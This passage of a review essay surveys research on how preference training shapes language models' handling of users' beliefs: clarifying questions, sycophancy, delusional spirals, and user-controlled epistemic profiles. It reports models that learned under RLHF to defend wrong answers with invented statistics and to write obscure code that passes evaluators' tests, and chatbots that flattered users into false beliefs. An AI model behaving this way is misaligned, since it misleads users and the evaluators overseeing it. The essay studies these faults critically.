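These experiments isolate the effect of preference training, because the models differed only in whether they had gone through it. They also point to the training data as a cause. In UltraFeedback, the synthetic dataset used for DPO on Mistral, 13.8% of the preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. Training on such pairs teaches a model to slightly favor answers over questions. Different pairs could teach it the opposite, so the result is evidence of a problem with the data more than with the method.

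The study measured attempts to check understanding but could not measure understanding itself, because the models were adding messages to old conversations and nobody replied. Asking more questions would not necessarily have helped. When the researchers instructed GPT-3.5 to ask questions where needed, it asked follow-up questions in 42.3% of turns, one and a half times as often as people did, but its choice of when to ask still agreed poorly with theirs.

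### Newer models act on outdated information

Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested much newer models on a related skill. The title refers to an assistant's uncertainty about a user's tastes. In their example, a user's taste is established when she says she prefers savoury food, becomes uncertain when she later mentions exploring local bakeries, and is revised when she says she has come to enjoy something sweet.

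The researchers distinguish five strategies for the assistant's next reply. It can act on the known taste, ask for missing information, check whether the taste still holds, hedge by offering options, or change course. The researchers asked annotators which replies they preferred in 500 dialogues across five languages. The annotators overwhelmingly wanted the assistant to act on an established taste. For an uncertain taste, they wanted it to ask, check or hedge, and for a revised taste, they also accepted a change of course. The researchers used these choices to define which strategies were acceptable in each case.

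They then tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 25,006 turns of simulated conversation.

| | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' choices that favoured acting on the known taste | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Model replies that mainly acted on the known taste | 83% | 59% | 52% |
| Model replies with an acceptable strategy | 83.1% | 36.9% | 47.9% |
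| Acceptable choices when models picked from four written replies | 90.3% | 82.4% | 83.5% |

The scores for uncertain and revised tastes look weaker when compared with chance. Three of the five strategies were acceptable for an uncertain taste and four for a revised one, so choosing a strategy at random would have scored 60% and 80%. Even GPT-5.4, the best of the eight models, scored only 62% and 68%. The models could score highly on established tastes without judgement, because the right strategy there is to act on what the user last said, which they tend to do anyway.

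The models usually identified a good reply when shown one, as the last row of the table shows. They could also write one when told which strategy to use, carrying it out on 95% of turns, but they were poor at choosing the strategy unprompted.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which counts only the dominant strategy in each reply. In the uncertain state, 91% of replies relied at least partly on the old taste, often alongside a question or a hedge. A reply that recommends a savoury dish and then asks whether the user would like something sweet could count as a failure, though many users would be happy with it.

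Dey and colleagues compared finished models, so their main result can't show that preference training caused the habit. Their annotators' choices are evidence against one explanation, that raters undervalue questions. When the user's taste was uncertain, annotators favoured acting on it only 8.5% of the time. But the researchers built the dialogues to make the uncertainty visible, and raters may not notice any in an ordinary conversation. Training models to match the annotators' choices in each state narrowed the shortfall in user acceptability by a third for unfamiliar users and conversational styles, while none of five prompting methods helped consistently. Preference labels can therefore teach a model to check, if raters can see that checking is needed.

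Challenging a user's belief is harder than checking her taste, since she may not welcome the challenge. In *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance*, Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026) offer a pragmatic account, based on how people use language in context, of why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. Listeners accommodate when they accept an unstated assumption without comment. For example, if a colleague says she has to pick up her sister, they accept that she has a sister without asking. Epistemic vigilance is the alertness that keeps people from believing everything they hear.

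Accommodating a speaker's assumptions usually makes conversation easier, but it can be dangerous. Suppose a man asks which herbal tea is the best replacement for his blood-pressure tablets. The question assumes that some tea can replace them, and an assistant that merely compares teas accepts that assumption. Preference training might encourage this if raters dislike being corrected. But a model could instead have learned it from ordinary text, since people accommodate each other all the time.

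### Can training make wrong answers more convincing?

A model that never asks questions may still give correct answers. The more serious criticism is that preference training makes users worse at noticing incorrect ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this with human evaluators, and other researchers have disputed the result.

The study used two tasks. In QuALITY, a model answers a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. In APPS, it writes a program to solve a problem. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each QuALITY answer with the passage in front of them, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. Both groups judged outputs from the same model before and after reinforcement learning, without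 knowing which was which, and earned more for correct verdicts.

Approval rose in every version of the experiment, but correctness barely changed. The table also gives the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as right.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, people's verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
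| QuALITY, people's choices between chatbot replies | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS, the two simplest tests of the program | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The paper's reported increases of 24.1 for QuALITY and 18.3 for APPS are therefore percentage points. Evaluators were as diligent after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

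The trained models had become better at defending mistakes. One gave a wrong answer about open-access journals and backed it with invented economic statistics, which an evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. Their incorrect programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, but often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

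Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the QuALITY models had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The training program cut each story to a few hundred tokens, which by GPT-4o's estimate left 86–88% of the questions without the information needed to answer them. The reward model saw the question, the options and the argument, but not the story. Training could therefore improve the model's arguments but not its answers. When Chandna et al. reran the original training, the final model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

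They then gave both models the whole story, switched to a newer language model that could read it and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy hardly improved. It didn't fall, though, whereas in the original set-up it had fallen as the reward rose.

The critics tested only the version of QuALITY that used people's choices between chatbot replies. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, so they haven't shown that people would judge the repaired model's mistakes correctly. The programming result also stands for now, although about a third of its problems were truncated too. A limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers said that truncation is common in practice, and that they had withheld the story to imitate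 raters who have no time to check a long article. They maintain that the deception was unintended.

Wen and colleagues did isolate a training step, since each comparison was between one model and its later self. For APPS, however, the reward came from a program's tests, not from a model of people's preferences. For QuALITY, the conditions were so unfavourable that the size of the effect is little guide to ordinary preference training. Both sides' results fit the formal account of misled raters, in which training goes wrong when whoever gives the reward can't see what matters. The model learned to persuade when the story was hidden, but the same kind of reward taught it to answer correctly once the story was restored. The critics also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems that learned from users'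 ratings.

### How agreement can mislead a careful user

Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, is the best-known fault that researchers trace to preference training. They suggest it arises because people often give good ratings to replies that agree with them. The worst suspected result of sycophancy is a delusional spiral, in which long conversations with a chatbot make someone very confident of an outlandish belief. In one 2025 case, an accountant who had begun using a chatbot for office work came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe.

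*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows that a sycophantic chatbot can mislead even a user who reasons perfectly. The paper's simulated user updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to learn from evidence. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which they are, and she starts out believing there is a 50% chance that they are.

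In each round of the conversation, the user voices an opinion, choosing "dangerous" or "safe" with the probability she currently gives to each. The chatbot then looks at two new pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth with probability 0.6. It reports one piece, and she updates her belief. An impartial chatbot picks the piece at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever will most increase her confidence in the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to make something up.

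Suppose she says that vaccines are dangerous, and the chatbot tells her about a severe allergic reaction. She takes the chatbot to be impartial. She would expect such a report 60% of the time if vaccines were dangerous and 40% of the time if they were safe, so her new belief is

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5} = 0.6$$

The calculation is right, but the chatbot chose the report to please her. She is now more likely to say "dangerous" in the next round, when a sycophantic chatbot would agree again and raise her belief to 69%. Her confidence passes 99% once she has heard 12 more reports of danger than of safety. The researchers call this a catastrophic spiral.

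Researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of chatbot sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but they happened in half of the conversations with one that was always sycophantic, because the user ended up with whichever opinion she voiced first. A chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of her opinion, caused fewer spirals than a sycophantic one, so agreement did harm beyond that of false information.

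Stopping the chatbot from saying anything false made spirals rarer but did not end them, because the chatbot could still mislead the user by choosing which truths to report. Suppose she says that vaccines are dangerous. Even though vaccines are safe, at least one of the two pieces of evidence will support her 64% of the time, and the chatbot can report that one. An impartial chatbot would report supporting evidence only 40% of the time.

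The other remedy is to warn the user. If she knew for certain that the chatbot always picked an agreeable truth, the report about the allergic reaction would raise her belief only to 57%. In the simulation, however, she had to work out how sycophantic the chatbot was as they talked. The warning made spirals much rarer, but they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the chatbot agreed so often that she learned to distrust it. Combining the remedies didn't eliminate the problem, because selected truths are harder to detect than inventions.

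The remaining risk to an informed user is small. By Bayes' rule, a user who starts out 50% confident and correctly models how the chatbot might behave will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues argue that even a tiny rate would affect many people when a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users.

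The simulation shows that sycophancy can cause false beliefs, but the sycophancy is an assumption, and the simulation doesn't include preference training. The simulated user's only source of information is also the chatbot, whereas a real person could ask a doctor, which would break the loop. On the other hand, real people don't reason perfectly, and some want to hear that they are right.

### Delusional spirals in real conversations

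Some real conversations resemble the simulation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages, too many to read closely, so a language model checked each one for 28 features, such as the chatbot claiming to be sentient. On a sample, its labels agreed moderately well with those of human readers (a kappa of 0.57).

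About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic by one count in the paper, and more than 80% by another. The chatbots described the user or the user's ideas as having grand significance in 37.5% of their messages. One said a user's insight was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions. Chatbots sometimes dismissed evidence against a user's theory. Conversations also went on longer after certain kinds of message. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long.

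The figure for sycophancy depends on a broad definition that includes summaries of what the user has just said, which appeared in 36.3% of the chatbots' messages. Shaikh and colleagues count restating as a kind of clarification, because it gives the other person a chance to correct a misunderstanding. A restatement such as "So you think your neighbours are watching you" might invite the user to reconsider or might confirm the suspicion, depending on what comes next.

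The sample is a bigger limitation. Many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and news reports had already featured some of them. The researchers also left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. This makes sense for describing what happens in a spiral, but the study can't show how common spirals are or whether sycophancy makes them more likely. Chatbots may have flattered people just as much in conversations that ended harmlessly. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. Moore and colleagues found correlations within these logs and did not compare models with and without preference training.

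### Do users approve of conversations that mislead them?

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at ordinary use instead, with a random sample of 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They looked for three ways in which an assistant might leave someone less in charge of their own life:

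- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could give the user false beliefs, for example if Claude confirms that the government is plotting against them.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user hands moral judgements to Claude, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over decisions that depend on personal values, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as Claude wrote it.

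A small model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. For conversations with moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or saying "it wasn't me" about a message that Claude had written.

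Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and 0.048% showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, the first would mean 76,000 conversations with severe potential daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Claude rarely invented the false claims. Most often it agreed with something the user already believed, and the next most common problem was giving precise answers to questions that nobody could answer precisely.

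To see whether users liked these conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a second set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. The pattern was similar across subjects, so differences between subjects, such as personal chats and coding, don't fully explain it.

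The ratings diverged when there were signs that a distortion had actually happened. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs up than average, while those whose value judgements or actions had been distorted gave far fewer. This is probably because people can't object to a false belief while they still hold it. The woman in London would have rated her conversation about bank hours well on the Tuesday and badly on Good Friday. The signs of distorted judgements and actions often included regret, and people who regret a conversation tend to rate it badly, so the low ratings in those cases follow almost directly from how the researchers identified them.

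These ratings are good evidence that, in real use, people can approve of a conversation without coming away with accurate beliefs. They don't show that users prefer to be misled, because each user rated a whole conversation and never saw what a more careful assistant would have said. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

The ratings also can't show that preference training made Claude behave this way. Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations during 2025, rising sharply around June, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the increase happened over several months, and the users who gave ratings, or what they were willing to talk about, may have changed too. The researchers don't attribute the increase to any one cause.

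They came closer to testing the cause by examining a preference model (also called a reward model) about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit one of the three distortions from an assistant, and had Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each. They then used the preference model to select the best reply from a growing number of candidates, a method called best-of-N sampling. With more candidates, the preference model's scores have more influence on which reply is selected. If the model favoured distorting replies, their share among the selected replies should therefore grow.

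The share did not change substantially. The preference model sometimes chose a distorting reply when a better one was available, but it had no strong preference for such replies, although the thumbs-up data might have suggested one. Training with this preference model would probably do little to discourage them either. The conversations were artificial, and the model that graded the replies sometimes gave different grades to replies with no apparent difference.

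## Is it enough to give users knowledge in the form they ask for?

Developers could let each user say how she wants to be informed, instead of inferring it from ratings. Nicholas Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025) set out a framework for this in *Epistemic Alignment*, their term for a match between how a user wants to receive knowledge and how a system delivers it. *Artificial intelligence in government* (2022) used the term differently, to mean how well the people affected by a government's AI system understand that system.

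### A profile for the user and one for the system

People often ask chatbots to cite reputable sources, admit uncertainty or include several perspectives. They have to write such requests in ordinary prose, and they can't easily check whether the chatbot followed them. Clark and colleagues represent these wishes as an epistemic profile with three parts:

$$E_u = \langle r_u, p_u, t_u \rangle$$

- $r_u$ is a number from 0 to 1 for how the user trades error against ignorance. At 0, she wants to avoid false information even if she misses some truths. At 1, she wants all the truths she can get, even if some falsehoods come with them. A patient might want to hear every suspected side effect of a drug, while someone writing a leaflet about it might want only the established ones.
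- $p_u$ is an ordering of possible responses by how well she likes their presentation. It is a partial order, which means that she need not have a preference between every two responses.
- $t_u$ is a list of yes-or-no choices about aids that help her judge how far to trust a reply, such as citations.

The system has a matching profile, $E_s = \langle r_s, p_s, t_s \rangle$, which describes how it actually delivers knowledge. An epistemic alignment problem exists when the distance between the two profiles exceeds an acceptable threshold:

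$$d(E_u, E_s) > \theta$$

Clark and colleagues leave the distance $d$ and the threshold $\theta$ undefined. As an example, suppose the distance is the average of three gaps, one for each part of the profile. The user has $r_u = 0.1$ and the system has $r_s = 0.5$, a gap of 0.4. Both rank short answers above long ones, so the second gap is zero. The user wants a source and a confidence level with each answer, but the system gives only the source. They differ on half of the aids, so the third gap is 0.5. The distance is 0.3, which is too large if the threshold is 0.2. If the system starts giving confidence levels, the distance falls to about 0.13, which is below the threshold.

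The framework breaks this problem into ten challenges. The right-hand column paraphrases instructions that real users wrote.

| Heading | Challenge | What a user asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic responsibility | Reducing the need for prompting expertise | Think carefully before answering |
| | Well-calibrated abstention | Admit it when you can't answer with high confidence |
| | Range of viewpoints | Give varied views on contentious subjects |
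| | Hedging language | Leave out moral advice and qualifiers |
| Epistemic personalisation | Frame-dependence | Use a formal tone in professional settings |
| | Ambiguity resolution | Ask for details if a question is unclear |
| | User attributes | Match my level of understanding |
| | Minimising sycophancy | Have opinions that may differ from mine |
| Testimonial reliability | Effective routing | Use code for any task that needs accuracy |
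| | Citation and reference verification | Support claims with credible citations |

This grouping follows Clark and colleagues' discussion. In the caption of their overview figure, they count three challenges under the first heading and three under the last.

Epistemic responsibility concerns the balance between error and ignorance. A chatbot must refuse often enough to limit the risk of spreading harmful content, but not so often that it withholds useful answers. Personalisation matters because the best answer can depend on who is asking. For example, eating with the left hand is acceptable in many countries but impolite in India, and a security professional needs different password advice from an ordinary consumer.

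Testimonial reliability concerns how far to take a chatbot's word for something. Citations should help users judge this, but Clark and colleagues point to an experiment in which even random citations increased people's trust. A user who asks for citations can therefore get them and become worse at judging what to believe.

### What users ask for and what products let them set

To see whether users care about these challenges, Clark and colleagues collected comments from Reddit forums about ChatGPT, Claude and the companies behind them. They used GPT-4o-mini to find comments in which people shared custom instructions, which a chatbot applies to every conversation, and ended up with 128 examples. They then used GPT-4o to mark the passages that addressed each challenge. Two human experts checked the labels and agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.89).

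About 92% of the instructions addressed at least one challenge, 80% addressed several, and all ten came up. Many users told the chatbot to challenge them, though none used the word "sycophancy". Some defined their own settings, such as a verbosity scale from 1 for brief replies to 3 for in-depth discussion.

The appearance of all ten challenges supports the framework less strongly than Clark and colleagues think, because they used GPT-4o to look for exactly those ten and the categories are broad. Even a request to think in Russian and write in English counted as frame-dependence. People who post their instructions on Reddit are also likely to care more than most about controlling a chatbot. The study covers only what these people asked for, and didn't test whether the instructions worked or left anyone better informed.

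Clark and colleagues then examined what OpenAI and Anthropic offered in early 2025. Two annotators coded documents that included OpenAI's Model Spec, the model cards for GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the release notes for both products. The Model Spec covered all ten challenges, though it gave few details on verifying citations. Anthropic's documents covered several but had little on hedging or the range of viewpoints. Both companies let users write instructions in prose, but neither offered a specific control for citation standards, uncertainty or the balance of perspectives, or a way to check whether a reply had followed the user's preferences.

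Some of these product findings were out of date by late 2026. ChatGPT gained structured settings in December 2025, as Engadget reported in *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025). But these settings affect the style of an answer, not the evidence behind it. According to OpenAI's help page, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, they control warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists.

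ChatGPT users can also now see "memory sources", which list the saved memories, past chats and custom instructions that helped personalise a reply. OpenAI launched the feature on 5 May (*ChatGPT release notes*, 2026) and warns that the list may be incomplete. The list also shows only that an instruction played a part, not that the reply followed it.

Clark and colleagues' description of Claude's Styles menu is also dated. In *Styles are moving to skills*, Anthropic announces that it is removing the menu and turning users' own styles into "skills", which users switch on with a typed command. Users can still describe what they want in prose.

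The main gap remains. Neither OpenAI's release notes from mid-August to the end of October 2026 nor Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) for the year to 12 November list a dedicated control for citation standards, uncertainty or the balance of perspectives.

Clark and colleagues propose adding such controls and marking in each reply how the user's preferences affected it. The product could also learn from the user's habits and explain the trade-offs between settings. However, Fidji Simo of OpenAI writes in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that, according to the company's research, many people prefer simple, guided control to a large number of settings, although power users want much finer control.

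### A satisfied user can still be wrong

Even with perfect controls, the profile would describe what a user wants from a reply but not what she believes. Two people with the same wishes and opposite beliefs would therefore have the same profile.

Suppose the woman in London had set her chatbot to give short, cautious answers with a link to an official source. It tells her that the banks will be open next Friday and links to her branch's usual hours. The reply meets every preference she stated, but next Friday is Good Friday, so she finds the bank closed.

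Because the framework's $p_u$ ranks whole responses, it can include a preference for replies that correct her mistakes, and she would probably prefer a reply that named the date. But she can't ask the chatbot to correct this mistake, because she doesn't know she is making it. She can only ask it to correct her whenever she is wrong, and to do that it has to work out what she believes. Resolving ambiguity and allowing for user attributes often require the same kind of inference, although the profile has nowhere to record the result.

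The omission matters more when a user wants agreement. A man who is sure that a vitamin will cure his migraines might like replies that agree with him, not mind some errors and want no citations. A chatbot that agrees with him and leaves out the evidence would match all three parts of his profile, so he would count as well served under the formula. Users' ratings of their conversations with Claude suggest that something like this happens in practice.

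Clark and colleagues write that they do not aim to satisfy preferences at the expense of everything else, because this could lead to sycophancy or weaken safeguards against harmful content. They also include sycophancy among their ten challenges. In their view, alignment involves both AI serving the outcomes people intend and people adapting to what AI can do.

This limit is sensible, but the formula doesn't include it. The distance between the man's profile and the chatbot's is the same whether his belief is true or false, and Clark and colleagues give no rule for when accuracy should outweigh his wishes. Any such rule would also risk paternalism. Their framework is useful as a checklist for designers and a vocabulary for preferences about knowledge, but it can't show whether a user has ended up with true beliefs.

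### Why a model's "probably" may differ from a person's

Requests for uncertainty have a similar weakness. A user may ask a chatbot to show how sure it is, and get replies full of "probably" and "it seems". In *Epistemic misalignment in human-AI systems* (Kejriwal, 2026), the computer scientist Mayank Kejriwal argues that people misread these words. He distinguishes four kinds of uncertainty:

| | Internal | Communicated |
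|---|---|---|
| Person | A degree of belief, or Bayesian credence | Hedges in ordinary language |
| Model | Frequentist risk, which training minimises over a body of data | Language shaped by preference training |

When a doctor says that a rash is probably an allergy, her patient takes "probably" as a sign of how strongly she believes it. Her belief rests on an understanding of what causes rashes. A model's internal uncertainty comes from training that reduces its average error on a large set of examples. Preference training then changes how the model talks, so it may write "probably" partly because raters liked cautious replies. According to Kejriwal, people think the model is expressing a belief when it has only learned to avoid a penalty.

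*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a broader version of this argument. It argues that a language model's output resembles human judgement mainly in its wording, and that the underlying process would still differ even if the output were accurate and well calibrated.

Both arguments are conceptual, and Kejriwal's contrast is less sharp in practice because people also hedge to be polite or to avoid blame. Someone deciding whether to rely on an answer mainly needs the model's "probably" to be well calibrated, which researchers can check however the model produced the word. A calibrated "probably" that appears in every reply technically meets the request for uncertainty but is of little use.

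### Help that depends on what the user knows

Preferences also can't cover possibilities a user has never heard of. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* reports that leading models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones. A student who gets one correct explanation and likes it has no reason to ask for the others.

Kaur and colleagues make this kind of ignorance central to their proposal, which starts from what the user knows instead of what she says she wants. They argue that any help an assistant offers without being asked should depend on the user's epistemic state. They draw on the philosopher Ann Kerwin's work on ignorance, which distinguishes gaps people recognise from gaps they don't.

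Suppose a patient with type 1 diabetes asks what is likely to happen if they catch the coronavirus. Their epistemic state might include:

- **A known known:** they have type 1 diabetes.
- **A known unknown:** they don't know how the infection would affect them, so they ask.
- **An unknown known:** they have a kidney condition but haven't thought to mention it.
- **An unknown unknown:** they have never heard that an infection can raise ketones, acids that are dangerous at high levels, and that they may need more insulin.

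A clarifying question could reveal the kidney condition, but it is much less likely to reveal the danger from ketones, because the patient doesn't know there is anything to mention. Kaur and colleagues classified existing approaches to proactive assistance and found that none fully addressed unknown unknowns. The closest were systems that explore a problem with the user.

They want assistants to have two kinds of grounding, a word they use differently from Clark and Brennan. Epistemic grounding means reasoning about what the user knows, is unsure of and has left unsaid. Behavioural grounding limits when and how the assistant intervenes, including how far it commits the user to a course of action. In the patient's case, epistemic grounding would mean recognising that they may not know about ketones. Behavioural grounding would mean briefly mentioning the risk and suggesting that they ask their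 doctor for a sick-day plan, instead of telling them to change their insulin dose.

Both kinds of grounding help an assistant follow Kaur and colleagues' rule that it should act only as strongly as its understanding justifies. They call breaking this rule "epistemic overreach". When its understanding is weak, an assistant should take only reversible steps, and it should pull back if new evidence suggests that it has misread the situation. It should also keep signs of doubt and disagreement visible, because removing them would hide evidence that something is wrong.

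Other researchers focus on when an assistant should interrupt or how much autonomy it should have. Kaur and colleagues accept that these questions matter, but say that the assistant first needs to understand enough to justify intervening. Their proposal lacks a way to measure whether it does. They leave open how to represent justified understanding and how an assistant could detect in time that its understanding was failing.

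### Can a system find what a user doesn't know?

Kaur, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried to put part of this idea into practice in *PROPER Agents*, the source of the diabetes question. Their system, PROPER, starts with an ordinary answer. A model trained on examples of successful help then proposes considerations the user may have missed. A ranking step selects a fixed number of them, which limits how much the system can add. Another model works them into the answer and may ask at most one clarifying question.

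The definition of a missing consideration shows how far this is from tracking knowledge. If $q$ is the user's question, $h$ the earlier conversation and $u$ the user's situation as a whole, the set of candidates is

$$\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{imp}}(u) = \{\, d : d \text{ is relevant to } u \text{ and } d \text{ is not expressed in } (q,h) \,\}$$

PROPER therefore treats anything relevant that the user hasn't mentioned as a possible gap in their knowledge. But people leave out many things they know. Someone who has had diabetes for thirty years may know about ketones and see no reason to mention them.

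Kaur, Gupta and colleagues tested PROPER on medical questions, online shopping and programming problems, with GPT-5 scoring the replies from 0 to 5. Adding PROPER to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised its average score from 2.19 to 3.86 on medical questions and from 2.34 to 4.06 on shopping. The gain on programming was smaller, from 1.26 to 2.13, perhaps because those tasks already state what the user needs. In direct comparisons, the version with PROPER won 84% to 93% of the time.

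These scores show that GPT-5 rated the additions favorably. The scoring guide rewarded proactive guidance, which PROPER was designed to provide. No patients or shoppers took part, and Kaur, Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that an AI judge can't replace evidence about users' satisfaction or what happens to them afterwards.

Assistants can sometimes get better evidence of what people know. ChatGPT has offered interactive quizzes since August 2026, and a learner's answers show directly which facts they have grasped. But few people would want to take a quiz before asking about an illness, so an assistant usually has to rely on much weaker clues.

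On the diabetes question, GPT-5 gave its highest rating to PROPER's reply, praising its advice on vaccination and other precautions. But the reply's only warning about blood sugar was that the infection could affect its control. GPT-4's reply warned about ketones and the possible need for more insulin, but it also played down the risk of serious illness. A patient who already knew about ketones might have learned more from PROPER's reply, while one who didn't might have needed GPT-4's warning, and the question alone doesn't show whether the patient knew.

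## Can the fit between a claim and a person's beliefs be measured?

An assistant that knew exactly what the diabetic patient believed would still have to judge how well a warning about ketones fits those beliefs. Obiso and colleagues propose a formula for this. They use "epistemic alignment" to mean the fit between a claim and one person's beliefs, given the evidence, rather than agreement between people. They call the resistance a claim meets when the fit is poor "dynamic epistemic friction".

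### Beliefs as sets of possible worlds

The model builds on dynamic epistemic logic, the logic of how information changes what people know and believe. It represents a person's beliefs as the set of possible worlds (ways things might be) that she has not ruled out. She believes whatever is true in all of them.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* gives the example of Ann and Bob, who each receive a card that is red or white and look only at their own, so there are four possible worlds. Both cards are red. Once Bob has seen his, two worlds remain possible for him, one for each colour Ann's card might be. When Ann truthfully says "I have a red card", Bob rules out the world in which hers is white, and only the real one remains.

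In the first version of this logic, from 1989, announcements are always true. Later versions allow false ones, which can make people delete the real world. The woman in London did this when she took the chatbot's answer to be about 3 April and deleted every world in which the banks close that day. If a friend now tells her that it is a bank holiday, she can't just delete more worlds, because none of the remaining ones fits the news. She has to bring back one she deleted. Obiso and colleagues say that friction occurs when someone can't reach her new beliefs simply by narrowing down the old ones.

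### Questions, evidence and accepted facts

A group also needs a record of its progress on each claim. In *Common Ground Tracking in Multimodal Dialogue*, Khebour, Lai and colleagues (2024) keep this record in three stores. QBank holds open questions, EBank holds claims with some evidence, and FBank holds claims that everyone accepts as true.

They designed the stores for the Weights Task, in which three people use a balance scale to find the weights of five coloured blocks. Each block could weigh 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 grams, so QBank starts with 25 yes-or-no questions. An answer moves to EBank when someone states it and to FBank when someone else accepts it.

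In one recording, a participant puts the red and blue blocks on opposite sides of the scale and says that they look "fairly equal". Another replies "yeah, I suppose", so the group now accepts that red and blue weigh the same. The first participant then says that each block weighs 10 grams, and the other answers "wait, let's see". Khebour and colleagues treat this reply as doubt, so the 10-gram claim stays in EBank.

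Their own rules give a different result. The group already knew that the red block weighs 10 grams, so once it accepts that the blue one weighs the same, the rules also add "blue = 10" to FBank. They therefore count a participant as having accepted a claim that he or she is about to question. People don't always draw the consequences of what they have agreed to, and a tracker built on the assumption that they do will miss some of their doubts.

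In Obiso and colleagues' account, a claim passes from one store, QBank, to another, EBank, if the evidence is sufficient and friction is low. It enters a third, FBank, only when friction is close to zero.

### Measuring fit by counting worlds

If $B$ is the set of worlds a person thinks possible, $\varphi$ is a claim and $E$ is the set of worlds that fit the evidence, then

$$\text{alignment}(\varphi, B, E) = \frac{|\{w \in B : \varphi \text{ is true in } w\} \cap E|}{|B|}$$

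The top of the fraction counts the person's worlds in which the claim is true and which also fit the evidence. The bottom counts all her worlds. Friction is then

$$F = 1 - \text{alignment}(\varphi, B, E)$$

Suppose someone considers ten worlds possible. The claim is true in six of them, and four of those six fit the evidence. Alignment is 4/10, or 0.4, and friction is 0.6. This graded measure doesn't quite match the earlier definition, under which there would be no friction because the person could accept the claim just by deleting the four worlds where it is false.

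The evidence term $E$ prevents flattery from counting as a good fit. In every world that the woman in London thinks possible, the banks are open on 3 April. Without $E$, a chatbot that repeated her mistake would get a perfect alignment of 1. If $E$ contains only worlds that fit the official list of bank holidays, the alignment of the false claim drops to 0.

But the correction also gets 0, because the banks are closed in none of her worlds. The formula gives the mistake and its correction the same friction, so an assistant can't use it to choose between them. The formula also depends on someone choosing the right evidence. If the chatbot took her branch's usual opening hours as the evidence, the false claim could score 1 again.

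Obiso and colleagues outline a procedure for reducing friction in a group. It finds the claims with the highest average friction, then either adds evidence for them or modifies them to better fit the participants' current beliefs. The participants update their beliefs, and the cycle repeats until average friction falls below a threshold or the procedure reaches its maximum number of rounds. Modifying a claim could mean explaining it in familiar terms, but it could also mean leaving out whatever the listener doesn't want to hear. The stopping rule doesn't separately test whether what the group has agreed on is true.

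### Measuring fit with vectors

For their experiment, Obiso and colleagues replaced worlds with vectors, which are lists of numbers. Each list has one entry per block, in the order red, blue, green, purple, yellow. The claim that red and blue both weigh 10 grams becomes [10, 10, 0, 0, 0], where a zero means the speaker said nothing about that block. The claim that blue does not weigh 10 grams becomes [0, −10, 0, 0, 0].

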